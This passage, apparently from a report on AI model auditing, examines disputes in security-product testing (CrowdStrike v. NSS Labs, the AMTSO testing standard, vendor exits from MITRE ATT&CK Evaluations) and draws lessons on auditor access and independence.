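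The server automates the easy part of the work, marking thousands of calculations in minutes, but a person still has to judge whether a laboratory's report is convincing. A hosted AI test could develop the same bottleneck if officials had to read every transcript before approving a model.

Long waits also affect security, because a company that repairs a flaw may have to choose between selling the validated version, which still has the flaw, and the repaired version, which is still being validated. An AI developer that updates its model every few weeks would face this choice repeatedly.

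Cryptography companies put up with the delays because federal customers require the certificate. The requirement also means that laboratories don't have to obtain the product themselves, since the company brings it to them. Testers without such a requirement to rely on have had a harder time.

### CrowdStrike against NSS Labs

NSS Labs, a company in Texas, tested security products and sold its findings to businesses that bought such products. It also did private tests for vendors, including CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike was unhappy with the private testing and did not want its Falcon product in a public comparison. NSS Labs got access to Falcon through a reseller and tested it anyway.

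In February 2017, just before a major security conference, CrowdStrike asked a federal court in Delaware to stop NSS Labs from publishing test results for CrowdStrike's product. CrowdStrike argued that NSS Labs had broken the product's terms of use and that the test was incomplete. The judge refused, and NSS Labs released its report.

The case was settled in 2019, when NSS Labs withdrew its findings. It acknowledged that the results were inaccurate and that it had not properly configured Falcon, whose attack-prevention features were not switched on. Because this statement was negotiated as part of a settlement, it is weaker evidence than an independent review would have been. But the fault it describes is plausible and serious, much like testing an AI agent with a poor scaffold.

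The dispute therefore centred on the right to obtain the product, though it did not stop publication. A vendor can shut out a tester who needs its permission, but a tester who obtains the product without permission may lack the help needed to set it up properly. One solution is to let the vendor check the configuration before the test but give it no veto over the results.

NSS Labs closed in October 2020 and blamed the pandemic. The lawsuit must have cost it money and damaged its reputation, but no public evidence shows that it caused the closure. Its competitors survived the pandemic, so its finances or business model probably mattered too.

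### A testing standard that vendors helped write

NSS Labs' second dispute was over who should set the rules for testing. In 2008 vendors and testers had founded the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), the industry body whose standards VirusTotal used. In 2018 AMTSO adopted a formal standard. Testers who follow it announce a test in advance, publish a plan, tell vendors how to take part and let them comment on the results.

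Such rules let readers see how a tester chose its samples and whether some vendors paid for extra services, and they let vendors point out a wrong setting before it ruins a comparison. However, advance notice also gives vendors time to prepare for the test, and a standard that vendors helped write may favour the testers they like.

In September 2018 NSS Labs sued AMTSO and the vendors CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET. It accused them of conspiring to boycott testers who did not follow AMTSO's testing standard, and objected to licence terms that stopped outsiders from testing products without permission. The defendants denied wrongdoing. NSS Labs dropped the case in late 2019, so no court decided whether there had been a boycott.

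The vendors had power over NSS Labs mainly because several large companies could refuse to supply or pay for products to test, which was harder to ignore than a standard it disagreed with. An AI testing standard should therefore be judged partly by what happens to auditors who reject it. If the labs give access only to auditors who follow a standard the labs control, auditors must follow it to do their work, even if it is nominally voluntary.

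### Three vendors leave MITRE's evaluations

MITRE, which runs CVE, also tests security products. In its ATT&CK Evaluations, staff imitate the methods of a known group of hackers and record what each product detects or blocks. Vendors pay to take part. MITRE publishes detailed results but doesn't rank the products, so vendors can choose the figures that make their products look best.

Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks withdrew from the 2025 round. Microsoft said it wanted to concentrate on its internal security programme and new products. The other two said they would rather spend their engineers' time on their own platforms and customers.

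These explanations are believable, because vendors need skilled staff to prepare for the evaluation and take part in it. But SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks had also both advertised 100% detection in the 2024 round, so they had little to gain from a harder test and might have spoiled their record. Neither company gave this as a reason, and their statements don't show how much it mattered.

MITRE's chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, acknowledged that MITRE had let its regular forum with vendors lapse, and said it would bring the forum back in 2026. MITRE went ahead with the 2025 round and expanded it to include attacks on cloud services. Eleven vendors took part, down from 19 the year before.

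Customers lost an up-to-date comparison of some of the largest suppliers because the three companies could withhold their products. Ownership did not decide this outcome, since MITRE owned the test and could run it without them. A sudden loss of funding did not decide it either, although MITRE lost each departing vendor's fee.

Reviving the forum may persuade some vendors to return, and their engineers may have sensible advice on making the test more realistic. But if MITRE wins them back by making the test easier or less embarrassing, customers will gain less from the wider participation. Large customers could help by refusing to buy products that have not been through the evaluation, as federal agencies do with unvalidated cryptography.
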